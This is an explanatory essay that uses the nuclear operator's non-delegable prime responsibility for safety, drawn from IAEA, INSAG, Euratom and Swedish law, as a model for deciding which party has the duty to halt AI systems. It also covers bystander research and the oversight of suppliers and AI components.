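# The operator's prime responsibility for nuclear safety as a model for the duty to halt AI systems

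## Who can stop a reactor and who can stop an AI system

International nuclear practice gives prime responsibility for a nuclear plant's safety to the organization licensed to operate it. That organization cannot pass the responsibility on, even though regulators, designers and contractors have safety duties of their own. So when a reactor may have to stop, everyone involved already knows whose job it is to stop it. Artificial intelligence has no equally settled rule. The company that trained a model, the company whose data centres run it, the business that built a product on it and a government may each be able to stop a dangerous AI system, at least in part, and it is often unclear which of them should act first.

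*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The operator's responsibility belongs to the last of these. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. The first objection is weaker when AI is compared with power plants, which companies run as a business under public supervision, but the others stand. Hatz responds that precedents can be useful even where they do not transfer, because studying them can show why a nuclear rule would fail for AI.

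### What a trip stops and what it leaves running

Most nuclear power plants make electricity by boiling water. In the reactor core, a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing heat and more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, so the process sustains itself. The *Full-Text Glossary* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants, defines this as a chain reaction. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. Staff can slow or stop the reaction with control rods, which are made of a material that absorbs neutrons.

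Engineers call the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction a trip, or a scram. According to the USA Today Network's *Glossary of key nuclear power terms*, the usual method is to insert the control rods quickly, either automatically or manually. The shutdown takes seconds. The NRC describes the equipment as highly reliable and counts its failure during a plant disturbance among the "worst case" accidents.

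A trip ends the chain reaction but does not stop all the heat, because the radioactive fragments of the split nuclei keep decaying and warming the fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter from an engineering handbook, treats this as a problem peculiar to nuclear generation. At the moment a reactor shuts down after a long steady run, decay heat is about 6.5 percent of its previous power. It falls to about 1.5 percent after an hour, 0.4 percent after a day and 0.2 percent after a week. For a large reactor that had been making 3,000 megawatts of heat, that means roughly 195 megawatts at first, 45 after an hour and 6 after a week. If nothing carries this heat away, the core can reach unsafe temperatures within hours or days and may melt.

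Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is the best-known example of why stopping a reactor safely takes more than halting the chain reaction. The reactors that were running in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power that cooling depended on. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, published by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), attributes the accident to a failure of cooling. After a shutdown, someone must still bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is under control and can stay that way. This takes pumps, electricity and trained people for a long time afterwards, so a person who could only press the shutdown button would be of limited use.

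### The parties at a plant

An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, wrote the agency's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). The advisers left it to "designers, manufacturers, constructors, regulators and operating organizations" to apply the principles. For stopping a reactor, these five parties can be reduced to three, plus the people at the controls.

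The licensee, or operator, is the organization with authority to run the plant. It can shut the reactor down and keep it cool, and its control room staff can trip the reactor at once. The regulator, an independent public body, can order a shutdown and withhold permission to restart. Its inspectors may be based on site (the NRC has at least two at every American site, with an office there), but they do not work the controls. A supplier, meaning any designer, manufacturer or contractor, can stop its own work or warn of a defect, but neither action shuts down a running reactor.

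Several parties can therefore demand a stop, and nearly every demand ends in the same control room.

### The parties around an AI system

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights or parameters, and has no equivalent of a reactor's control room. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and afterwards anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run it. Who can stop a model therefore depends heavily on who has the file.

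Under hosted access, the company that trained the model (the developer) keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can refuse requests from one customer or from all of them. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each download is a separate copy that the developer cannot recall.

The host is the company whose data centres run the model, and is sometimes the developer itself. It can shut off the machines or close an account, though it may know little about what a customer's machines are computing. A deployer, such as a bank that uses the model to answer customers, can switch off its own product, but this doesn't stop other uses of the model. A state authority can order any of these companies to act if the law gives it that power and the company is within its jurisdiction, but it can seldom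 shut a system down directly.

"Halt" is also a looser word than "trip". It covers several acts that different parties can carry out, and each leaves something running:

| Halt | Who has the means | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the training of a model | Developer; host, if it owns the machines | Finished models already in use |
| Suspending use inside the developer's own company | Developer | Service to outside customers |
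| Withdrawing a model from users | Developer, under hosted access; host, for its own machines; deployer, for its own product | Copies of the weights held elsewhere |
| Cutting off a tool, such as a mailbox or a payment system | Deployer, or whoever runs the tool | The model, with its other tools |

An AI system is easier to stop than a reactor in one respect, because it gives off no decay heat once halted. But a halt can leave a task half done, with some files changed and others not, or cut off a service that a hospital relies on. A host that shuts off the machines may be unable to fix either problem. If a model's weights are open, no party in the table can halt every copy. The table covers only who is able to halt a system, not which company should have a duty to do so.

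### When several people could act

Giving more parties the power to stop a dangerous system may not make everyone safer, because a person who knows that others could also act feels less obliged to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and joined a discussion of college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and plead for help. Only the current speaker's microphone was live, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Some students believed that only they could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. The experimenters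 timed how long each student took to leave the room, and ended the trial if the student had not left after six minutes.

Before the recording cut the victim off, 85 percent of the 13 students who thought they were alone with him went for help, compared with 62 percent of the 26 who believed there was one other listener and 31 percent of the 13 who believed there were four. The groups' average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds respectively. Everyone in the first group went eventually, compared with 62 percent of the last. Those who stayed put were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help, and had never decided against it. Students who believed that others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected them.

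But the victim needs only one person to help. If each of *n* bystanders independently has a chance *p* of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This gives about 84 percent for five bystanders at 31 percent each and about 86 percent for two at 62 percent, both almost the same as for a single bystander. By the end of the seizure, the extra people had neither raised nor lowered the victim's chance of being helped, but they had delayed the help. Darley and Latané used the same formula to calculate that, 45 seconds in, the victim had about an even chance of having been helped if there was one bystander and no chance if there were five. For a hazard that grows by the minute, the delay is the more worrying result, though it comes from experimental groups of 13 people.

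Later research on real emergencies is more encouraging. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, and the odds that someone intervened rose by about 10 percent with each additional bystander. The definition of intervention was fairly broad, since a calming gesture counted. Still, the result fits an earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies.

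The two situations differ in what people could see. Onlookers at a street fight can see that it is a fight and can watch one another. The students heard a voice through a headset and could not see anyone else. When asked afterwards what had crossed their minds, 26 of 65 ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening" and 20 had suspected a fake. An AI system causing obvious damage in public would be more like the street fight. An odd pattern in a log, which a developer, a host and a deployer can each see only in part, is closer to what the students faced, and an early halt would be most valuable in such cases.

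### From people to organizations

The bystander experiments apply only partly to companies, which are not bystanders themselves. They apply best to employees. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) used a survey at a large company and two experiments to study whether employees report problems to managers. It found that the more widely colleagues knew of a problem, the less willing any one of them was to raise it. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where two of the researchers worked, the survey covered 132 employees and their managers, and the result held after accounting for whether people felt safe to speak and thought that speaking would help. A fault that a whole engineering team knows about may therefore take longer to reach someone who can order a halt.

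The mechanism must be different between companies. The students could not telephone each other, but a host can telephone a developer and write into a contract who acts when. A host's reluctance to stop a paying customer's system has more to do with revenue than with the fear of looking foolish, which held some of the students back. Authority can be spread across several organizations, as can the blame when none of them uses it.

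So many people contribute to what a large organization does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. He described it among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and extended it to complex organizations generally in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Punishing individuals can be unfair to those who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organization lets culpable individuals escape punishment. Thompson argues that both weaken the incentive to act responsibly. He also examines the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will," which a host or a deployer might well make. If the excuse works for one party, it works for all the others, and no one is responsible.

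Thompson discusses the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers. Three companies had made identifiable mistakes, and at the time of the explosion the crew could not have said who was in command. Several government agencies shared oversight of the rig but none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks "probably contributed to the disaster". In the nuclear industry, NucNet's *Japan thought major nuclear accident was simply unthinkable, says IAEA Fukushima report* quotes the IAEA's director-general as saying that the 2011 accident exposed weaknesses in regulation, with responsibilities divided among several bodies and authority not always clear. Both judgments were made after the fact about single disasters, so they cannot show how often divided authority does no harm.

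Thompson proposes designating particular people as overseers, with enough independence and knowledge for the role, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. He admits the irony that this involves even more people. But his overseers monitor an organization's structure and recommend changes to it. They are not on call to shut down a machine, so his argument supports naming someone but doesn't show that whoever is named would act quickly.

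Darley and Latané did not test the effect of naming one person as first responsible, either. Their quickest helpers believed that no one else could hear the seizure; nobody told them that they were first in line among several listeners. A named party might behave like the lone student, but the others might then relax because the job now belongs to somebody else. In a small variation of the experiment, five women believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, so they could easily have left the matter to that person. All five went for help before the seizure ended. This result is encouraging, but five people are too few to settle whether naming one party as first responsible makes a timely stop more likely when several parties can stop a dangerous system.

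## What the principle says and what it leaves to others

The nuclear field adopted the rule that one party has prime responsibility for safety decades ago, without waiting for experiments to show that the rule works. It is now the first of the ten principles in the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which the agency sponsors jointly with eight other international bodies, including the World Health Organization. The document is written for senior officials who may not be nuclear specialists, and it states and explains the rule in little more than a page.

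### The wording of Principle 1

Principle 1 places the prime responsibility for safety on "the person or organization responsible" for any facility or activity that creates radiation risks. Taken alone, this is nearly circular, because it assigns responsibility to whoever is responsible. Paragraph 3.4 resolves this by tying the role of licensee to an authorization to operate, so anyone can find out who is responsible for a plant by checking who holds its licence. According to the UK Government, two companies hold the site licences for all of Britain's power reactors that still contain fuel or are under construction, and they have primary responsibility for safety under UK law.

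Under paragraph 3.5, the centre of the rule, the licensee keeps the prime responsibility for safety throughout the plant's lifetime, and "this responsibility cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers, constructors, employers, contractors and the firms that ship radioactive material also have "legal, professional or functional responsibilities" for safety under the same paragraph.

A licensee can still delegate work. If a contractor fits a faulty valve in a cooling line and a government inspector overlooks it, the contractor has broken its contract and perhaps the law, and the inspector has done a poor job. But the licensee is responsible for running the plant with a faulty valve, and the contractor's and inspector's failures do not reduce that responsibility.

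Paragraph 3.6 requires the licensee to keep up the necessary skills, train people, set up procedures that maintain safety "under all conditions", check the quality of the plant's design and equipment, and control all the radioactive material and waste. It does not list stopping a reactor separately, though a licensee could hardly maintain safety under all conditions without being ready to stop one. Paragraph 3.7 also calls for arrangements to keep responsibility and funding in place over the long term, because waste can need care for many generations.

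Under footnote 5, a company that runs a facility without a licence is still responsible for its safety. The responsible party is therefore whoever holds the licence or, if there isn't one, whoever runs the facility. Footnote 6 adds an exception that the government or an employer may assume responsibility "under some circumstances", which the text does not list. Elsewhere, the text does require government authorities to provide for control of radioactive sources for which no other organization has responsibility, including "orphan" sources that somebody has lost, abandoned or stolen.

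Paragraph 3.10 requires the regulator to have legal authority, competence, money and staff, to be free from undue pressure, and to inform and consult the public. It then repeats that the prime responsibility rests with the licensee, presumably because so long a list of duties could lead readers to think that safety is the regulator's job.

### Where the idea of dilution comes from

The rule is older than the 2006 document. INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, issued a set of principles, INSAG-3, in 1988, partly because the Chernobyl accident two years earlier had underlined the need for principles common to all countries. The 1999 revision, *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-12), reproduces the 1988 material "with minor clarifications or changes", so its wording on responsibility is probably close to the original.

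The advisers gave the operating organization the "ultimate responsibility" for safety and added that this is "in no way diluted" by the work and duties of the regulator or of the firms that design, build and supply the plant. Adding inspectors or contractors therefore does not reduce the operator's responsibility, even if ten organizations have duties concerning the same valve.

The advisers also stated a condition that Principle 1 leaves out, that the operating organization is in complete charge once it takes possession of the plant, with "full responsibility and commensurate authority". A company that had to answer for a reactor but needed someone else's permission to shut it down would have the responsibility without the authority. During design and construction, the operator has less direct control, and the advisers expected it to review and audit other firms' work.

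According to the advisers, the regulator licenses, inspects, requires corrections and can withdraw a licence, but it "does not attempt to take the primary responsibility for safe operation away" from the operator, because doing so "has the potential to reduce safety levels". They did not explain how, but two explanations are plausible. The operator's staff might work towards passing inspections and stop looking for faults that no inspector has asked about. And a regulator that had made the operating decisions would later have to judge its own work.

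INSAG returned to the subject in 2017 with the IAEA report INSAG-27, *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*. INSAG-27 argues that the operator must lead in the supply chain because it "has the most to lose" if suppliers' work is unsafe. Without the operator's leadership, responsibility can become so diffuse that "no single entity feels responsible". This is much the same mechanism that Darley and Latané had proposed for bystanders, with companies in the place of bystanders.

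### From advice to law

Both INSAG reports are advisory. In his foreword to the 1999 report, the IAEA's director-general noted that the agency had not asked member states to comment on the draft and that its board had not adopted it. The board did approve the 2006 principles, but they bind very few parties, so a licensee's legal duty has to come from another source.

| Text | Whom it binds | What gives it force |
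|---|---|---|
| IAEA, *Basic Safety Principles* (1999), and IAEA, *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017) | Nobody | The standing of the advisers |
| IAEA, *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) | The IAEA, and states in operations that the IAEA assists | Approval by the IAEA's board; other states may adopt it |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), Article 9 | States that have joined | National reports and review by other states |
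| Amended Euratom safety directive (2014), Article 6 | EU member states | Each state's duty to put it into national law |
| Sweden's Act on Nuclear Activities (1984), section 10 | Licensees in Sweden | Orders from the regulator; fines or up to two years in prison |

Article 9 of the Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), obliges each state to ensure that prime responsibility "rests with the holder of the relevant license" and to take steps to see that the holder meets it. The treaty defines a licence as an authorization "to have the responsibility for" a stage in a plant's life, such as its construction or operation, so a company that accepts the licence also accepts the responsibility. But the article binds states and creates no duty that a court could apply directly to a company. Enforcement is also mild. The preamble calls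 the treaty an "incentive Convention", and states report on what they have done and answer one another's questions at meetings no more than three years apart.

The European Union put the same rule into a directive, which member states must carry out through their own legislation. Under Article 6 of the nuclear safety directive, as amended by *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), the licence holder has the prime responsibility and cannot delegate it. This responsibility covers the activities of contractors and subcontractors that might affect nuclear safety. *Council Directive 2011/70/Euratom* (2011) also bans delegation for facilities that handle spent fuel and radioactive waste. European law is stricter on this point than Article 9 of the Convention, which has no such ban.

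Sweden is an example of what legislators have to change when they write the rule into a statute. Until 2017 a Swedish licensee could, with official approval, hire another company to carry out measures that the law required of the licensee itself. The approved contractor then also counted as a licensee for parts of the act, including the parts on the regulator's orders and criminal penalties. The Swedish Government's 2017 bill *Ökad kärnsäkerhet* ("Increased nuclear safety") proposed abolishing this approval to remove a potential lack of clarity about who was ultimately responsible. The licensee would then have to satisfy itself that its contractors had the people and skills they needed.

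The bill's new section 10 states that the licensee "is responsible for safety in the activity". The section does not use the words "prime" or "delegate". Ministers said the changes gave the licensee "the full responsibility", a phrase that also appears in English in the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Our safety and security work*. Sweden adopted the European ban on delegation largely by removing the provision that had allowed a second company to count as a licensee. Parliament has since amended the act again. *SFS 2026:587* (2026), published in the official statute series Svensk författningssamling, ties the licensing of nuclear facilities to a new law on government approval.

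During the consultation on the 2017 bill, Greenpeace objected that the bill clarified the licensee's responsibility but also loosened it. Licensees would have to improve safety only as far as was "possible and reasonable", which Greenpeace feared would let them settle for less than they could achieve. The government answered that a licensee must take every possible measure unless it is unreasonable in relation to the safety gained. They disagreed about how much the licensee has to do, and naming a responsible party doesn't settle that. A licensee may know that the decision to stop is its own and still argue that stopping would be unreasonable.

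### Prime responsibility is not sole responsibility

None of these texts makes the licensee the only responsible party. INSAG found in 1999 that national practices varied too much for it to define everyone else's formal duties, but it set a minimum. Designers, manufacturers and constructors must provide a sound design and equipment that meets its specifications. INSAG also gave technical societies and scientists a responsibility for professional standards.

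The group wrote in 2017 that the operator has the primary responsibility for safety and the regulator has the primary responsibility for independent oversight. The government answers for the system as a whole. A regulator that inspects badly has therefore failed at its own task, whatever the operator did, but the operator cannot use the bad inspection as an excuse.

The state is also responsible. According to the Convention's preamble, "responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the State having jurisdiction" over a plant. This is consistent with Article 9 because the state and the licensee answer to different parties. Accidents can cross borders, and the state owes its treaty obligations to other governments. It meets them by making sure that a licensee is responsible for each plant. If an existing plant is unsafe and cannot be upgraded, Article 6 requires the state, as well as the licensee,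 to plan for its shutdown.

The word "solely" does appear in European law, in a recital of *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom*. The recital quotes conclusions from 2007 under which decisions on safety actions and supervision "remain solely with the operators and national authorities". This wording covers both operators and authorities, and it appears intended to keep EU institutions from making such decisions.

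Sweden keeps prime responsibility with the licensee partly through the order of safety reviews. *Sweden’s tenth national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), published by Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, describes the procedure. Before the regulator reviews a safety matter, the licensee must carry out a primary safety review and then a second, independent one. If the licensee wants to modify the plant in a way that changes its safety report or its operational limits and conditions, it must notify the regulator first. The regulator reviews the plan and can prohibit it, but does not issue a formal approval that the licensee could cite if the modification went wrong.

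Sweden doesn't follow this logic fully. A new plant typically needs the regulator's approval before construction, trial operation and regular operation. The *Fundamental Safety Principles* likewise allow a plant to start up only after the regulator is satisfied with its safety measures. In law, the operator can remain fully responsible despite these approvals, but a manager who has just received one may find it harder to keep questioning whether the plant is safe.

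### How well supported the claim about dilution is

The phrase "in no way diluted" can be read as a statement of law or as a claim about behaviour. As a statement of law, it needs no evidence, because legislators can make it true by refusing to accept "the inspector passed it" as a defence. As a claim about behaviour, it means that the operator's managers stay as alert as they would if nobody else were checking, which could easily be false. The 1999 report cannot show that it is true, because INSAG's advisers explained that their principles describe "the situation that exists in well managed circumstances", and we most need to know what happens at badly managed plants.

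The advisers cited no study or case for either their warning about regulators that take over or the 2017 sentence about diffusion. The 2017 sentence also concerns only an operator and its suppliers, so applying it to a decision to stop a reactor while a regulator stands by requires a further inference.

Some support comes from the Swedish Government, which traced the European wording on contractors to problems in many member states, where long chains of contractors and subcontractors had made responsibility for safety hard to handle in practice. However, it gave no examples and did not identify any Swedish licensee that had become careless because of the old approval rule. The bystander experiments offer little support here, because a utility and its regulator can talk to each other.

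Adding a regulator makes a plant less safe only if the licensee relaxes enough to outweigh the faults the regulator catches. Suppose that a licensee working alone misses 10 percent of serious faults, and that a regulator misses half of the faults that get past the licensee. If the two work independently, 5 percent of the faults escape both. If the licensee relaxes because the regulator is there and begins to miss 20 percent, 10 percent escape both, the same as when the licensee worked alone. In general, a regulator that misses a fraction *b* of the faults improves safety as long as its presence multiplies the licensee's miss rate by less than 1/*b*. If *b* is one tenth, the licensee could miss nine times as many faults and the plant would still be slightly safer than it was without the regulator.

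A complete takeover looks much worse in the same example, because if the licensee stopped looking for faults, only the regulator's check would remain and half of the faults would escape. INSAG's warning makes sense on these assumptions, but the figures are invented. Real ones would be hard to get because nobody can count undetected faults.

The calculation also assumes that the two parties miss different things. The IAEA's 2017 report recounts that before the Fukushima accident, Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and that international reviewers had examined its regulatory system in 2007. Even so, the plant's design basis, the regulator's questioning and the emergency preparations all had weaknesses. People throughout the system assumed that Japanese plants were safe and tended not to challenge that assumption. When a licensee and its regulator miss the same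 things, the second check catches very little. Fukushima is not good evidence for or against the claim about dilution, though, because the report's explanation is that everyone believed the plants were safe, which is a different failure from each party leaving the problem to another.

INSAG's advisers wanted more people to ask questions. They called for a strong industry, regulator and set of outside stakeholders, such as parliaments and local residents, with several layers of review inside the industry and the regulator. This is in tension with their own warning, because each new reviewer is another party that might be expected to catch the fault. They relied on the operator's leadership to prevent complacency. They had long experience of the industry and may well be right, but they argued from judgement, without comparing plants or countries that had a clearly named responsible party with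 others that did not.

### The five working parts

The arrangement in these texts has five parts, and another industry could copy some of them without the others.

1. One named holder. The licence supplies the name, and the responsibility falls on whoever runs the facility if there is no licence. INSAG's advisers carried this up to the company's board, which they regarded as the body that holds the licence. They expected it to put nuclear safety ahead of profits and share value.

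2. No delegation. The holder can pay others to do the work but cannot pay them to take over the responsibility. It cannot always escape by losing its licence, either. In Sweden, Riksdagen's published report explains, a company whose operating licence the authorities revoke is still responsible for waste and decommissioning.

3. Authority and competence to match. The holder needs the power to act and enough expertise to know when to use it. The 2017 advisers wanted a licensee to be an "intelligent customer" that can judge the services it buys, and to give decisions to people with the right qualifications. They also wanted internal safety overseers who sit outside the chain of managers running the plant and can report directly to the chief executive.

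4. Duties for others that do not dilute the holder's. A supplier that discovers a defect in its own equipment has a job to do, and so has an inspector who notices a worrying trend. Neither of them can assume that the licensee already knows, and the licensee cannot wait for either of them to speak.

5. An independent regulator that can stop operation without taking it over. The Convention requires states to separate the regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy, and to provide for the suspension and revocation of licences. If the industry fails in its responsibility, the regulator can order a stop, but the licensee's staff still have to carry it out.

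## How an operator stays responsible for its suppliers' work

A licensee cannot delegate its responsibility, yet it buys almost everything in its plant from suppliers, including the reactor design, the pump casings and the control software. If its own staff could not tell good work from bad, its responsibility would only mean accepting blame after something went wrong.

Under *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA's 2025 draft revision of its requirements for running a plant, the licensee's prime responsibility for safety includes supervising designers, suppliers, manufacturers, constructors and contractors (paragraph 2.1). The licensee must specify contracted work in writing, approve it before it starts, supervise it and make sure the contractor's people are qualified (2.5). It must also have a process for choosing suppliers, with specific arrangements for items the plant has never used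 before, and it must monitor and audit the suppliers it chooses (2.15 and 2.16). The IAEA sent the draft to member states for comment, and the 2016 edition applies until the new one is adopted.

### Knowing the design and judging the work

These tasks need people inside the licensee who understand the plant. Over several decades, parts wear out, manufacturers stop making them, and the engineers who knew why a pipe had a certain thickness retire. INSAG addressed this problem in the IAEA's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003). The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* explains that INSAG-19 calls the entity within the operating organization responsible for the safety of the plant's design the "design authority". Paragraph 2.14 of the IAEA draft requires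 every licensee to have a design authority.

*Design Authority Capability* (2025), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that the design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant, report to the board, and have the final say on design changes. The design authority should know why the design is as it is and be able to reproduce the original calculations if necessary, normally with help from the original designer. It also needs formal authority to recommend suspending operations if it believes staff are running the plant unsafely. Because it can recommend a stop but not order one, ONR also looks for a process to settle disagreements between the design authority and the plant's operators.

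Few licensees can know every component in depth. They may make outside firms, often the original designers, responsible for keeping detailed knowledge of some systems. ONR calls these firms "responsible designers". The design authority must still understand their results, and it needs a plan in case one of them goes bankrupt or is taken over.

INSAG also wanted the licensee to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the capability to recognize when work is needed, specify it, set standards, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it. ONR allows "embedded contractors", who train and work under the licensee's own arrangements, to act as the intelligent customer. A licensee could therefore use contractors to check other contractors' work, though ONR expects it to justify its balance of employees and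 embedded contractors.

### One pump, from specification to acceptance

For example, a licensee might have to replace a pump that cools the reactor core after a trip. Its design authority uses the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the plant is safe to run, to work out how much water the pump must move, how quickly it must start and how strong an earthquake it must survive. The licensee then puts these figures into a written specification.

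The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Regulator's Role in Assessing Licensee Oversight* (2011), written by senior regulators from nine countries, recommends that an operator assess a manufacturer's technical ability, quality controls, finances and trustworthiness before signing a contract. The regulators add that the best bid is not necessarily the cheapest, and that online auctions in which suppliers undercut one another may be unsuitable for safety equipment.

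The contract includes a quality plan, which lists each stage of manufacture, the checks at that stage and who signs for them. At some stages, called hold points, the manufacturer must wait until the licensee has inspected the work. The contract also gives the licensee and its regulator access to the manufacturer's and any subcontractors' factories, which may be abroad. The licensee needs this clause because a nuclear licence gives it no general right to enter another company's premises abroad. An AI developer would likewise have to get that right from a cloud host by contract.

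If a pump's casing comes out two millimetres thinner than specified, the manufacturer has to report this even when its engineers are sure that the pump will work. The design authority checks how the thinner casing affects the safety case, then either accepts the part in writing, which ONR calls a concession, or has the manufacturer rework it. The manufacturer doesn't make this decision because, although it probably knows more about casings than anyone at the plant, it doesn't know what else in the plant depends on this one.

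When the finished pump arrives, the licensee checks it and its records against the specification and formally accepts it. British law still requires the manufacturer, as a supplier of equipment for use at work, to take steps to warn the licensee if it later discovers that the design creates a serious risk. But the licensee has to decide whether to keep using the pump after such a warning.

### What goes wrong when a licensee buys too much

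Licensees have good reasons to hire specialists, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency treats contractors as a normal part of the team, but it is concerned that licensees may lose their own knowledge. In the decade before 2011, experienced staff retired without passing on what they knew, written procedures did not capture all of it, and fewer students entered the field. Licensees also concentrated on their core business and contracted out more work to control costs. Those that had relied heavily on contractors for key activities found it harder to understand their own safety cases when they wanted to upgrade old plants.

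A licensee that can no longer judge a contractor's work may hire an independent inspection agency to judge it. The agency is also a contractor, so the licensee must define its task and oversee its work. Hiring another agency to check the first leaves the same problem, so the licensee ultimately needs someone on its own staff who knows enough to disagree with its contractors.

Contracts can also create unintended problems. A manufacturer may want to keep its drawings secret, but the licensee needs them for the life of the plant, which may outlast the manufacturer. Long supply chains give counterfeit parts more opportunities to enter. When a design moves between countries, engineers may replace its steel bars with the nearest local standard size and significantly change the structure's strength. On some large construction sites, the contractors between them spoke more than five languages.

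With a "turnkey" plant, one consortium designs and builds everything and hands over a finished reactor, which appeals to countries without nuclear experience. The regulators found it hard to say who the "controlling mind" was during construction, meaning the organization that directed the activities covered by the licence. It could be the designer, the builder, the future operator or some combination that changed over time. The regulators advised the future operator to take part in construction and commissioning so that it would learn enough to take over the design.

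These observations come from experienced regulators, who did not count how often each problem occurred or compare plants that used many contractors with plants that used few. ONR names four cases in which decisions about contractors contributed directly to events or near misses: the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. None of the four involved an operating reactor, so they are better evidence for the general warning about contractors than for any claim about how often contractors' work endangers a running plant.

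### AI as a purchased component

A licensee is responsible for an AI tool it buys, just as it is for a pump it buys. *ONR's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (ONR, 2024) accepts that companies may pass some AI governance to their suppliers, but says that "legal accountability remains with the dutyholder", the company with the legal duties. When ONR published this in April 2024, nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector had used AI for a critical safety or security function.

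Five months later, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which they said was neither requirements nor official guidance. One of their examples is an AI tool that studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and suggests which maintenance to cut. Although the tool isn't used on the reactor, a turbine that gets less maintenance may shut down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor trips that follow put extra demands on the safety systems. The regulators expect the nuclear operator to manage this risk, which a supplier that knew only about turbines might not see.

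An operator will find it hard to be an intelligent customer for an AI tool. According to the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, control room staff can memorize the logic circuits of conventional equipment and readily notice when a circuit malfunctions, whereas many AI systems give users little information about how they reach an output. In 2024 the three regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component was to fail. ONR's standard for a design authority includes knowing why a design is the way it is. A plant that buys a large AI model seems unable to meet that standard, and the model's developer might not meet it either.

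The regulators suggest relying on the equipment around the AI. If a simple conventional device keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, the licensee has less need to predict every way the AI could fail, and its engineers can understand the device and test it in the usual way. This would suit a tool that adjusts a valve, but it is harder to apply to one that advises people, because a safe range for written advice is not easy to define. Human checking is a weak substitute, since staff may stop looking closely at a tool that is usually right.

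Accepting an AI system also differs from accepting a pump, which stays the same after inspection apart from wear. Test results for an AI system can quickly go out of date, because some systems change as they take in new data, and even a fixed model can perform worse when conditions no longer resemble its training data. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it, the plant could end up using a component that its design authority never accepted. The licensee could reduce this risk with a contract that treats every update as a new purchase, but it would have to run the older model while its engineers test the new one.

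AI companies, nuclear vendors and licensees have also proposed using AI to draft the documents that support a licence application. Guerra and Khlaaf oppose this in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that the paperwork exists so that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them", and that language models make errors which reviewers could easily miss. Much of their evidence on errors comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Their point about understanding holds whatever the error rate, because engineers learn nothing from a document they neither wrote nor studied, even if it is flawless and whether AI or a consultant wrote it. ONR lists safety cases among the areas in which a licensee typically needs an intelligent customer, so it evidently expects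 licensees to buy in some of this work. Licensees need the same knowledgeable reader for a draft written by AI.

### When the vendor knows more than the licensee

Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional ones, and vendors hope to build many copies of each design. Some of the buyers may be small organizations. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, new and small operating organizations may struggle to provide a design authority, and buyers of large turnkey plants find it even harder to develop and keep full knowledge of the design.

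ONR accepts that a new plant's vendor may own the design. The licensee then has to show how it will build up its own design authority and keep the vendor under contract for as long as possible. A small company could perhaps manage this with a few very good engineers, provided it ran the reactor itself.

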